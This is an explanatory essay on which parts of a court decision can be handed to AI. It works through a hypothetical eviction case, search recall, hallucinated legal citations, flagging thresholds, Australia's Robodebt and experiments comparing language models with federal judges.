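# Which parts of a legal decision should not be delegated to AI, and what human review can do

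## What a legal decision consists of and what it means to delegate part of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in courts ranges from software that makes scanned documents searchable to systems that draft rulings. Programs in between summarise long files, suggest relevant case law, or estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Hardly anyone objects to making documents searchable, but judges and lawyers disagree about where such help should stop and what a person must do with a system's output before a court relies on it. The same questions come up in tribunals, arbitration (where the parties choose a private decision-maker) and wherever officials decide on a benefit, a visa or a tax bill.

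One common answer is to let AI process the material and leave the judging to humans. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, defended this view in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks AI can be invaluable for managing and summarising large volumes of material, above all in complex fraud cases, but that it should never displace the judge. His reasons are that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings" and that judging depends on impressions and moral and emotional responses as well as analytical logic. He wants people to check AI-generated material for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy. He adds that people will be less willing to accept an adverse decision if it seems to come from a machine, and he doubts that the gains will be as large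 as ministers hope.

Sumption combines several claims that need different evidence. Whether AI lacks empathy depends on what machines can do. His claim that losing parties accept human decisions more readily is about how people react, and it could be true even if a machine judged flawlessly. His demand for a check on moral sensitivity is also hard to reconcile with the division of labour he proposes, because if a summary can lack moral sensitivity, then writing the summary is already part of the judging.

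Official policy in England and Wales follows the same division. In its October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says AI is to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". *AI useful to courts, but must never replace human judges*, an opinion piece in Kenya's The Standard, lists the permitted tasks as finding precedent, summarising arguments, flagging inconsistencies and organising evidence, and describes this boundary as an emerging global consensus.

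That overstates the agreement. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who leads the civil courts of England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, wants human judges at the centre of final decisions that affect people's lives. But *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that he treats it as an open question which decisions humans must always make, and when a person or business may consent to one made by a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Vos also predicted that AI will enter every aspect of the work of lawyers and judges, which is much more than Sumption expects. The High Court judge Joanna Smith went further and told a London conference that there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making. Her examples were straightforward traffic and parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*).

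### The steps of a decision

Whether material can be separated from judging depends on where judging begins. A legal decision has roughly eight steps. The court receives documents, and someone finds the ones that matter. The judge establishes the facts, chooses the law that governs them, applies it, exercises whatever discretion the law leaves, gives reasons and signs the ruling. Judges do not always take these steps in order. After choosing the law, a judge often goes back to the file for facts that had seemed unimportant.

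In an invented example, a landlord asks a court to evict a tenant for rent arrears. The rent is 900 a month, and the landlord's ledger shows arrears of 2,100. The tenant lost a warehouse job in the spring and has since fallen ill. The 140-page file contains the lease, the ledger, the landlord's letters, the dismissal letter, a year of bank statements and a letter from a hospital. One bank statement includes a transfer of 450 to the landlord that is missing from the ledger. The landlord says the money was for an old repair.

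The law in this case is simpler than any real housing statute. A landlord can obtain an eviction order if the arrears come to at least two months' rent and the tenant has had a reasonable opportunity to pay. The judge may suspend the order, which lets the tenant stay in the flat as long as she keeps to the judge's conditions.

These provisions leave the judge different amounts to decide. The two-month threshold is a *rule*, which fixes the result once the facts are known. Anyone who knows the rent and the arrears can calculate whether the threshold is met. "Reasonable opportunity to pay" is a *standard*, which requires evaluation rather than calculation. Two reminders in ten days may be enough for a tenant in good health but too little for one in hospital. The power to suspend is a *discretion*, a choice among lawful results. One judge might suspend the order on condition that the tenant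 pays instalments of 100 a month, another might refuse, and an appeal court could find both decisions lawful.

| Step | In the eviction file |
|---|---|
| Receiving documents | The court registers the claim and scans the 140 pages |
| Finding the relevant ones | Someone picks out the ledger, the bank statement with the transfer, the reminders and the hospital letter |
| Establishing facts | The judge decides what the 450 was for, and how ill the tenant was when the reminders came |
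| Choosing the law | The judge identifies the provisions on arrears, opportunity to pay and suspension |
| Applying it | The judge compares the arrears with the threshold (rule) and decides whether the opportunity to pay was reasonable (standard) |
| Exercising discretion | The judge decides whether to suspend the order, and on what conditions |
| Giving reasons | The judge explains the findings and the choice to both sides |
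| Signing | The judge issues the ruling and answers for it |

The transfer of 450 shows why the early steps matter. The threshold is two months' rent, which is 1,800. If the money paid for a repair, the arrears are 2,100 and exceed the threshold. If it was rent, they are 1,650 and the claim fails before the judge considers reasonableness or suspension. Applying the rule takes only simple arithmetic, but the outcome depends on whether someone notices the bank statement and whose account of the payment the judge believes.

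Suppose a program summarises the file and leaves out the transfer. Nobody asked it to weigh anything, so its task is permitted under Sumption's division, but the omission may still determine the outcome. The summary could also leave out the hospital letter, with less visible results. The judge would still reach the standard and the discretion, but would consider them as if the tenant had simply stopped paying.

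### Delegation and assistance

*Delegation* means letting a system's output settle a step of the decision, whether or not a human formally signs it. *Assistance* means letting a system supply material for a step that a human still carries out. The same software can serve for either, depending on what the person does with its output. If a program produces a chronology of the tenant's payments, a judge who checks it against the bank statements has had assistance, while one who copies the arrears from it into the ruling has delegated a finding of fact, even if the judge writes every sentence of the ruling unaided.

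A single decision can therefore contain both, with degrees of AI involvement in between. This also means that a signature shows who is responsible for the ruling, but not who or what decided the steps leading to it.

Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo who moved from a domestic violence court to a civil court. He took the post expecting to use AI, because the work there was repetitive and its volume, in his word, absurd. He and his staff built a workflow around it. He distinguishes this from blind delegation, saying that they check everything. If they do, he is right by the definition above. But his defence depends entirely on how well they check, and the volume of cases that led him to AI also limits the time they have for checking.

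Checking what is in a draft will not reveal what the system left out of it. In the eviction file, a judge could verify every line of a summary against its source and never come across the transfer. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), argue that the AI rules issued by Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's judiciary, still leave decisive stages of judging without control.

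Arrangements for human involvement also differ in whether a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a *human in the loop*, a judge must clear every eviction order before the court issues it. A person who only monitors the system lets outputs take effect without approval and intervenes when something looks wrong. Descriptions of a system can leave unclear which arrangement it uses. According to The Standard, semi-automated systems in Estonia's small claims procedure can generate payment orders from what the parties enter, for claims below a set amount, while humans oversee jurisdiction and whether the papers reached the defendant. That description could fit an official who clears every order or one who checks a sample each week. If the papers went to a defendant's old address, only the first arrangement would ensure that someone looked at the case before the order became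 binding.

Requiring a person to approve each output is the stricter arrangement on paper, but it is *meaningful review* only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. A reviewer who approves outputs without an examination that could have changed the result is *rubber-stamping*. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation over other evidence, makes even conscientious people more likely to do this.

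### Document tools, risk scores and language models

Document tools work on the first two steps. They convert scans into text, sort files by type, search them and attach *flags*, which mark a document, person or case whose score has passed a threshold. In the eviction case, such a tool might flag the hospital letter as medical evidence, or miss it because the scan was poor.

A *risk score* is a statistical estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Developers take past cases with known outcomes, measure which recorded characteristics went along with those outcomes, and combine the characteristics into a formula. The court enters the new defendant's characteristics and receives a score. If the formula is well calibrated, a score of 30% means that about 30 in 100 people with that score went on to reoffend, but it does not identify which 30. Such scores bear on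 the court's discretion, for instance in bail and sentencing. A housing court could use a similar formula to estimate whether the tenant would keep up instalments, and consider the estimate when deciding whether to suspend the order.

A *large language model* (LLM) is a system trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents. Unlike the older tools, the same model can be used at every step between receipt and signature. It can summarise the file, propose the governing law, apply it to the tenant, suggest conditions for a suspension and write the reasons. Judges at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice use a system called Logos to produce case reports and draft decisions, as Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* when the court was about to train them to use it.

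Unlike search tools, LLMs can also produce authorities that do not exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), reports a US federal judge's account of a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write the same memo. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so the anecdote cannot be used to estimate error rates in general.

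In Brazil's courts, AI projects that generate text already outnumber those that classify or predict. *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), an inventory by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), counted 82 generative projects, 57 predictive or analytical ones, 17 that combined the two and 13 of other kinds. Courts had 92 projects in regular use.

### How far judges use AI now

The most recent large survey also comes from Brazil, where the National Council of Justice collected questionnaires from 1,041 judges. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reported the results in December 2026. Of these judges, 84% use AI at work, up from 13.3% in 2024, and 67.1% use it often. Among the users, 67.3% draft documents with it and 66.1% summarise case files. While 97.1% say they always review the output, 62.1% never disclose that they have used AI and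 only 5.5% disclose it systematically.

Motta gives no response rate, so it is hard to tell how well the 1,041 respondents represent their colleagues. The figure for review needs more caution than the rest because judges are reporting on their own diligence, and "review" can mean anything from a glance at the draft to a fresh reading of the file. Without disclosure, the parties have little chance to check what judges report.

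Federal judges in the United States report much lighter use. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 (22.3%) answered. Just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Of the 110 judges who answered the question, five said they used AI to "inform decisions" and two said they used it to "make decisions". According to Law360 Pulse's *What's Holding Back More Judges From Using AI*, judicial codes of conduct forbid using AI to make decisions. The survey did not define either phrase, and two respondents are too few to support a conclusion.

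The gap between the countries is widest in drafting. The Brazilian figures together imply that about 57% of all respondents there draft documents with AI. In the American survey, 16.4% use it to draft or edit documents of any kind, and only 1.8% use it to draft documents for the case record, such as orders and opinions. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the American judges answered in December 2025, a year before the Brazilian figures appeared, and use in Brazil rose steeply after 2024. Access to tools probably matters too. Brazilian courts have built their own generative systems, whereas several American judges complained that they had no approved tools. US state courts looked similarly hesitant in 2025. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) describes a survey of 443 judges and court staff in which 17% said that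 their court used generative AI, although 68% reported staff shortages.

Nearly four in five of the federal judges in the sample did not reply, which could bias the results either way. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, or heavy users more reluctant to admit their use. Respondents were also inconsistent about what counts as use. Fifteen judges who had reported using particular AI tools said a few questions later that they did not use AI in their work.

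The judges' comments show that they set different limits on AI in their own chambers. One lets clerks do research with AI but does not allow it "to reason or write for us". Another permits AI summaries of large volumes of material, but only inside established legal databases. A third accepts any source, including AI, if the result is correct. One in five formally prohibits AI in chambers, though some of these make an exception for research, and about one in four has no official policy. Some do not know whether their clerks use AI. Such a judge may mistake an AI summary of the tenant's arrears for a clerk's own reading of the file, and rely on it although no person has compared it with the bank statements.

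## Document capture, search and flagging

Even sceptics such as Lord Sumption would let AI process documents. Their position depends on AI doing this work reliably, or at least on its mistakes mattering little because a judge still decides the case. Some errors are easy to see and correct, but others remove material from the case with no sign that it is missing, so the judge has no reason to look for it.

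### Turning paper and speech into text

Text recognition software locates the lines in an image of a page and estimates which characters they contain. It works well on clean print and less well on handwriting, faint photocopies, tables and text with stamps across it. If it reads 99% of characters correctly, it still makes about 20 mistakes on a page of 2,000 characters. Mistakes in ordinary words rarely matter to a reader, who can guess what "tenancv" should be. Wrong digits are harder to notice. If the transfer of 450 in the eviction file becomes 150, it looks like any other payment. Misread words can also make a search miss a document. If the software garbles the hospital's name, a search for that name will not find the letter, and nothing in the results will show that it is missing.

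Speech-to-text software transcribes a hearing by estimating which words best fit the sounds. Accents, technical terms and people talking over each other cause errors, and a missing "not" can reverse a witness's evidence. Everyone in the courtroom can read a live transcript as it appears and correct it while they still remember what the witness said. This safeguard depends on someone watching the screen, and it is unavailable if the court transcribes a recording months later for an appeal.

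Some courts may publish rulings only after removing names and other identifying details. Software can find most of these details, but it may miss some or remove so much that the ruling is hard to follow. One missed detail can be enough to identify the tenant. If her name appears 40 times, the software has a 99% chance of catching each mention, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one mention remains is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The true figure could be quite different because real errors tend to cluster. For example, the software may miss a misspelt surname every time. Even if every name is removed, neighbours might recognise her from the warehouse job, the illness and the name of the town.

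### Search: recall and precision

A search of a large file is harder to check because nobody knows in advance what the file contains. Simple tools look for words the user chooses. More advanced tools learn from documents that a lawyer has marked as relevant or irrelevant, then score the rest and return those with the highest scores.

Suppose a fraud case involves 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are relevant. The tool returns 3,000 documents, and 1,700 of these are relevant.

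| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 1,700 | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| Discarded | 300 | 96,700 | 97,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of the relevant documents that the tool finds, here 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%. *Precision* is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, here 1,700 out of 3,000, or 57%. Low precision wastes the lawyer's time, but she notices it as she reads the 1,300 irrelevant documents. She does not notice low recall, because the 300 relevant documents the tool missed are among the 97,000 that nobody will open.

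Other figures for the same search look much better because 98% of the documents are irrelevant. Only 0.3% of the discarded documents are relevant, and the tool classified 98.4% of all documents correctly. A tool that returned nothing would classify about 98% correctly. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, warns of the same problem in predicting crime. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

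To estimate recall, someone has to check the discarded documents, usually by drawing a random sample, which must be large when relevant documents are rare. A lawyer who samples 500 of the 97,000 should expect to find one or two relevant documents, but she has about a 21% chance of finding none. She might then wrongly conclude that the search had missed nothing.

It also matters which documents the tool missed. If the 300 are near-copies of documents it found, the loss is trivial. If they are handwritten notes, or messages in which the fraudsters used a code word, they may be the best evidence in the case. People reading 100,000 documents would miss some too, so an imperfect tool may still be the better choice. A court needs recall figures for both the tool and human reviewers to judge that.

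### Summaries

Any summary leaves things out, so writing one requires judging what matters. Two accurate summaries of the eviction file could favor different parties. One might report that the landlord's ledger shows arrears of 2,100 and that the tenant did not pay after two reminders. The other might report that the parties dispute a payment of 450 and that the tenant fell ill after losing her job. If a judge read only one summary, the choice of summary would affect how the judge first saw the case.

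LLMs can also distort what they include, for instance by turning "the tenant says she paid" into "the tenant paid". If each sentence of the summary cites a page of the file, the judge can catch this by checking the page. She can find an omission, like the missing transfer, only by reading the file itself, and then the summary has saved little time. If she reads only the summary, she has delegated part of the fact-finding.

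### Invented and misused authorities

An LLM working without a database generates text likely to follow the request, and legal citations are easy to imitate because they always have the same format. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects cases involving fabricated citations, gives this explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He adds that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to check that a citation is real is to look it up.

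Newer models do not always invent fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations in legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The series ends in late 2025, so it does not show how 2026 models would perform. The tasks also resembled filings in which courts had found fabrications, and may have been harder than everyday legal questions. Newer models cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which makes checking slower even where the error rate is low.

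Commercial legal research tools retrieve real documents first and have the model answer from them, which is meant to keep it from inventing material. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that these tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the finding as covering answers that were incorrect or that their sources did not support, so a tool could fail even if every case it cited was real. The paper argues that a legal claim should be tested by whether the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. A real housing decision from another country would fail that test in the eviction case.

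Error rates also differ between kinds of source. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of references to legislation. These figures count real sources that the models misquoted as hallucinations. The models tested included o3, which newer systems have overtaken.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what LLMs do when the right authority is not among the options. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case without stating its holding (the point of law the case decided). The models had to choose from five possible holdings or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six LLMs still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these items. They were small, cheap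 models running at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may well do better.

Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong holding in 30% of the items without a correct answer, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the items that had one. Combining the two kinds of model worked better. Accepting the best LLM's answer only if a decision model agreed halved the LLM's wrong citations, but a person had to review the items on which the models disagreed.

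Wrong citations reach courts often. Charlotin's database lists matters in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By the time of Demir's paper in October 2026, it contained 2,203, and in 933 of these matters someone had cited a real authority for a point that it does not support. The database omits errors that nobody caught, and part of its growth may come from courts checking more carefully. Readers also cannot use it to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because that requires the total number of such filings.

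Judges and arbitrators appear in the database too. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a more serious case from Mississippi, where a federal judge issued a temporary order against a state law on the teaching of diversity. The order cited a non-existent appeal decision, misidentified parties, quoted invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The court said that a law clerk had used generative AI, and it called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the region vacated the injunction and ordered that the case be reassigned to another judge. The invented statements went beyond faulty legal research because they put evidence into the case that nobody had given.

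Software can help check citations, but like any search, it involves a trade-off between recall and precision. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added LLM-generated statements of what cases had decided. Their best system, an agent that ran GPT-5 with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was only 55.0%. If both figures refer to the same set of citations, precision was about 41%, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The system caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references. It could reduce what a clerk has to read, but a clerk who checked only its warnings would miss some errors and spend much of the time on sound citations.

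### Dividing the work by task

These failures make it hard to separate harmless assistance from the real work of judging. One approach in legal scholarship instead ranks court tools by how much they contribute to the substance of the ruling.

| Grade | What the tool does | In the eviction case |
|---|---|---|
| Administration before and after the decision | Answers routine questions, registers claims, formats and anonymises rulings | Tells the tenant how to file a defence |
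| Organising | Extracts, sorts and filters existing material, transcribes hearings | Lists all bank statements by date |
| Summarising | Selects and condenses information | Reduces the 140 pages to two |
| Detecting features | Generates information that the judge did not have, such as similar cases, predictions or signs of lying | Estimates whether the tenant would keep up instalments |
| Answering case-specific questions | Applies the law to facts that the judge supplies | Answers whether two reminders in ten days gave her a reasonable opportunity to pay |
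| Drafting | Proposes one or more complete rulings | Writes an order that suspends the eviction, with reasons |

The scale is part of an argument against judges and machines working together on the same task. People who monitor a capable system tend to become less attentive and gradually lose the skill they would need to correct it. Their presence also makes everyone more willing to accept a tool that is not good enough to work alone. The proposal is to split judicial work into separate tasks and give each one to a person or a machine. Machines could take over administration and organising once someone has established that they do these tasks well. Where the contributions of judge and machine cannot be separated, courts should decide openly who does the task, even if that means prohibiting AI for some of it.

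Admitting that nobody will correct a transcription tool's output has a practical advantage over making general promises of human oversight. The court then has to test the tool as if every error will stand. A court that expects judges to catch the errors can skip the test and may never find out how many they miss.

But a task can cause harm even if it is separable from the decision. Search is a form of organising, which is near the bottom of the scale, but the search in the fraud case left out 300 relevant documents. The scale ranks tools by what they add to a decision, so it is a poor guide to the damage they do by leaving something out. The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line by exempting purely ancillary administrative tasks, such as anonymising rulings, from its rules for high-risk systems.

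Whether a task is separable also depends on the instructions. A judge who asks for every bank statement from March defines the task completely, and anyone can check the result against the dates. If she asks for every *relevant* document, the tool also has to determine what bears on the case. In the eviction file, the hospital letter has no bearing on whether the arrears reach two months' rent, but it matters a great deal to whether the tenant had a reasonable opportunity to pay. Identifying the letter as relevant requires some understanding of the law, which brings the tool closer to answering case-specific questions.

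### Thresholds as value choices

Flagging raises a further problem, because someone has to decide what score triggers a flag. Imagine that a housing court wants to find tenants who may be too ill to respond to a claim, so that staff can telephone them. Of 10,000 files, 200 concern such tenants. Software scores every file, and the court can choose between two thresholds.

| | Files flagged | Ill tenants found | False alarms | Ill tenants missed |
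|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 900 | 170 | 730 | 30 |
| Higher threshold | 250 | 120 | 130 | 80 |

With the lower threshold, the court finds 50 more ill tenants and makes 600 more unnecessary calls, or 12 for each additional tenant. The court can use statistics to calculate this ratio, but not to decide whether finding the additional tenants justifies the calls. It should choose the lower threshold only if it considers missing an ill tenant more than 12 times as bad as making an unnecessary call. A better scoring system would reduce the number of unnecessary calls for each additional tenant found, but unless it made no errors, the court would still have to weigh missed tenants against unnecessary calls.

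Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about criminal risk scores, which are moderately accurate. A lower threshold labels more harmless people as dangerous, while a higher one misses more people who will reoffend, and they call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. Demir had to quantify a similar trade-off between wrong citations and unnecessary reviews. Knowing of no empirical estimate for legal research, Demir tried weighting a wrong citation the same as an unnecessary review, 5 times as heavily, and 10 times as heavily.

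Setting the threshold is therefore a small policy decision. If a supplier sets it as a technical default, a private company has decided how many ill tenants the court may overlook, and the judges may not know that there was a choice to make. An unflagged file does not look like a decision either, because it goes through the ordinary procedure, where the tenant loses by default.

### Robodebt: from flag to debt

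A flag does limited harm as long as someone investigates before acting on it. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when that step is removed. The government had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A discrepancy could mean that someone had been overpaid, but it could also have an innocent explanation. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which quotes the official inquiry's report at length, describes the earlier procedure. Each year officers investigated about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. Before raising any debt, they checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details.

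Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016. It covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had been reviewing. The department now asked recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes for periods five years earlier. If they did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

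In a simplified example, a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. While out of work, she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26 to get $500 a fortnight. It then treats her as having earned $500 in each fortnight she was out of work, and issues a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to. Australian law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight, so averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

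Many recipients never had a real chance to object. Only about 40% of recipients in the pilots had made contact, and some letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging. In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser confirmed that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts and repaid the money it had collected through averaging (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

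Robodebt, often cited as a failure of AI, involved no machine learning. It divided one number by another and applied fixed rules to the result. The inquiry called it "a system of business rules" and "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) argues that this simplicity made the harm entirely predictable. The case shows that a tool can do great damage without being complex or opaque, though it is not evidence of how machine-learning systems behave.

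The department did the equivalent of lowering the threshold and removing the telephone call in the housing example. Officers had already examined the most suspicious files from those years, so the remaining discrepancies were less likely to reveal large overpayments and needed more checking per dollar recovered. But the scheme could not deliver its savings with that much checking, because officers would have needed more than four decades to work through the cases at 20,000 files a year.

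Automation and officials' conduct both contributed. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the warning. A better algorithm would not have stopped officials from misleading others. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and that in 2017 another had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government.

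Having staff involved would not have been enough either. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which officers handled the cases but still relied on the tax office figures to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. The older procedure had protected people because officers were expected to find out what someone had actually earned before demanding money, and could legally compel employers to tell them.

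## Judgement: applying open standards to a particular case

Robodebt went wrong over questions that had correct answers. An employer's payroll could show what someone had earned in a given fortnight. No record can show whether two reminders in ten days gave a sick tenant a reasonable opportunity to pay. Lawyers who want to keep machines away from such questions usually rely on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

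1. Legal rules do not settle every case.
2. Deciding the remaining cases takes judgement, the faculty of deciding well where no rule fixes the answer.
3. Machines calculate but do not judge.
4. Courts should therefore not delegate these cases to machines.

People rely on pocket calculators, which do not understand arithmetic, because their answers are right. Opponents of delegation must therefore also show either that calculation leads to worse decisions, or that a decision reached without judgement is defective even if a good judge would have made the same one. Experiments can help with the first claim but cannot settle the second.

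### Where rules run out

Almost everyone agrees that rules leave some cases open. Legislators use words like "reasonable" because they cannot foresee every illness, lost letter and late wage payment. More specific rules can also be unclear. In a standard example from legal philosophy, a ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers ambulances and prams.

Applying precedent also requires judgement. Suppose an appeal court once held that three reminders in four weeks were enough for a tenant who was travelling abroad. The sick tenant was also away from home, but only the traveller chose to be. Rinker, drawing on the legal scholar Edward Levi, points out that similarities "do not select themselves". Someone has to decide which facts matter, and the resulting rule depends on that decision.

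Still, some cases under an open standard are easy. If a healthy tenant with 20,000 in the bank ignored twelve reminders over a year, any competent judge would find that she had a reasonable opportunity to pay. The argument against delegation therefore applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. But someone has to recognise which cases are hard, and in the eviction file that depends on finding the hospital letter.

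Kieffaber (2025) recalls the chess champion Garry Kasparov's loss to the computer Deep Blue, and the worry that every profession might turn out to be chess with more squares and rules. The comparison fits the two-month threshold but fits "reasonable" less well, because the rules of chess define winning, whereas a standard does not define the right answer in advance.

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeal judge, asked an LLM whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. UChicago News reports that he described the answer as helpful, although the point did not decide the case. Some judges and scholars hope that LLMs can supply evidence of what ordinary people mean by a word, which would leave less room for a judge's own preferences. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* calls this a false promise. A speaker at a panel described in Harvard Law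 School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* objected that the answers depend on random and arbitrary choices in the models' design. *LLMs in Court* found that small changes to a prompt and differences in the models' design materially affected their legal conclusions. A judge who words the prompt and picks the model is therefore still making choices that could affect the answer.

### Reckoning and judgement

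In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed the premise that machines do not judge. He calls what computers do *reckoning*, or calculating with representations such as numbers, words or categories, however sophisticated the calculation. *Judgement*, in his sense, is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. People who judge take their representations to be about a real world, care whether those representations are true of it, and give them up if they are not. Smith argued that neither machine learning nor any successor yet proposed would lead to judgement.

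In the eviction case, a system that reckons might record two reminders, ten days and one illness, then look up how courts had decided similar combinations. A judge might notice that both reminders went to the flat while the tenant was in hospital. She would then conclude that the relevant number is how many reminders the tenant could have read, rather than how many were sent.

Smith's idea of judgement combines an ability with an attitude. The ability, which researchers can test for, is noticing that a description of the case has left out something important. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that scholars have traditionally seen the main weakness of automated systems as their inability to identify features of a case that were new but intuitively relevant. Its experiments suggest that this may no longer be true, and it credits LLMs with "some genuine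 conceptual competence" in applying rules.

For Smith, judgement requires caring whether the decision is right. Testing a system's outputs cannot establish whether it cares, because a system that does not care could produce the same words. Judges do not always care either. A judge who pastes a standard paragraph on reasonableness into her fortieth eviction order of the day is only reckoning, in Smith's terms. Because his distinction is between ways of deciding, a court cannot ensure that its judges use judgement just by keeping machines out.

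### The war-crimes appeal and the car accident

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago compared LLMs with human judges by giving the models cases that researchers had earlier put to US federal judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used an appeal in a war-crimes case, which came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* ("AI as judge"), a Czech account of their work. OpenAI's GPT-4o received the facts, the legal arguments, the relevant law and a summary of earlier rulings, and had to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

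The researchers varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. The 31 judges in the original experiment showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken the same test decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by rewriting its instructions, but did not succeed.

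With 31 judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges decided each version, so a few decisions could change the pattern. The effect of sympathy was also modest. In UChicago News's account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, the defendant's attributes influenced the judges "at the margins".

The follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary problem, deciding which state's law applies after a car accident. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* ("OpenAI GPT-5 outperforms federal judges in a legal reasoning experiment") describes the set-up. In the original test, some of the 61 judges decided the case as a Wyoming court, which must follow a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. Others decided it as a South Dakota court, which follows a standard that the law of the state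 with the most significant relationship to the dispute applies. The researchers took that to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant appeared more sympathetic.

Computertrends gives the results for the judges and seven models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
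| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5 or on the judges. The results of the two experiments therefore conflict on whether sympathy sways judges, and the evidence that it does comes from the smaller one.

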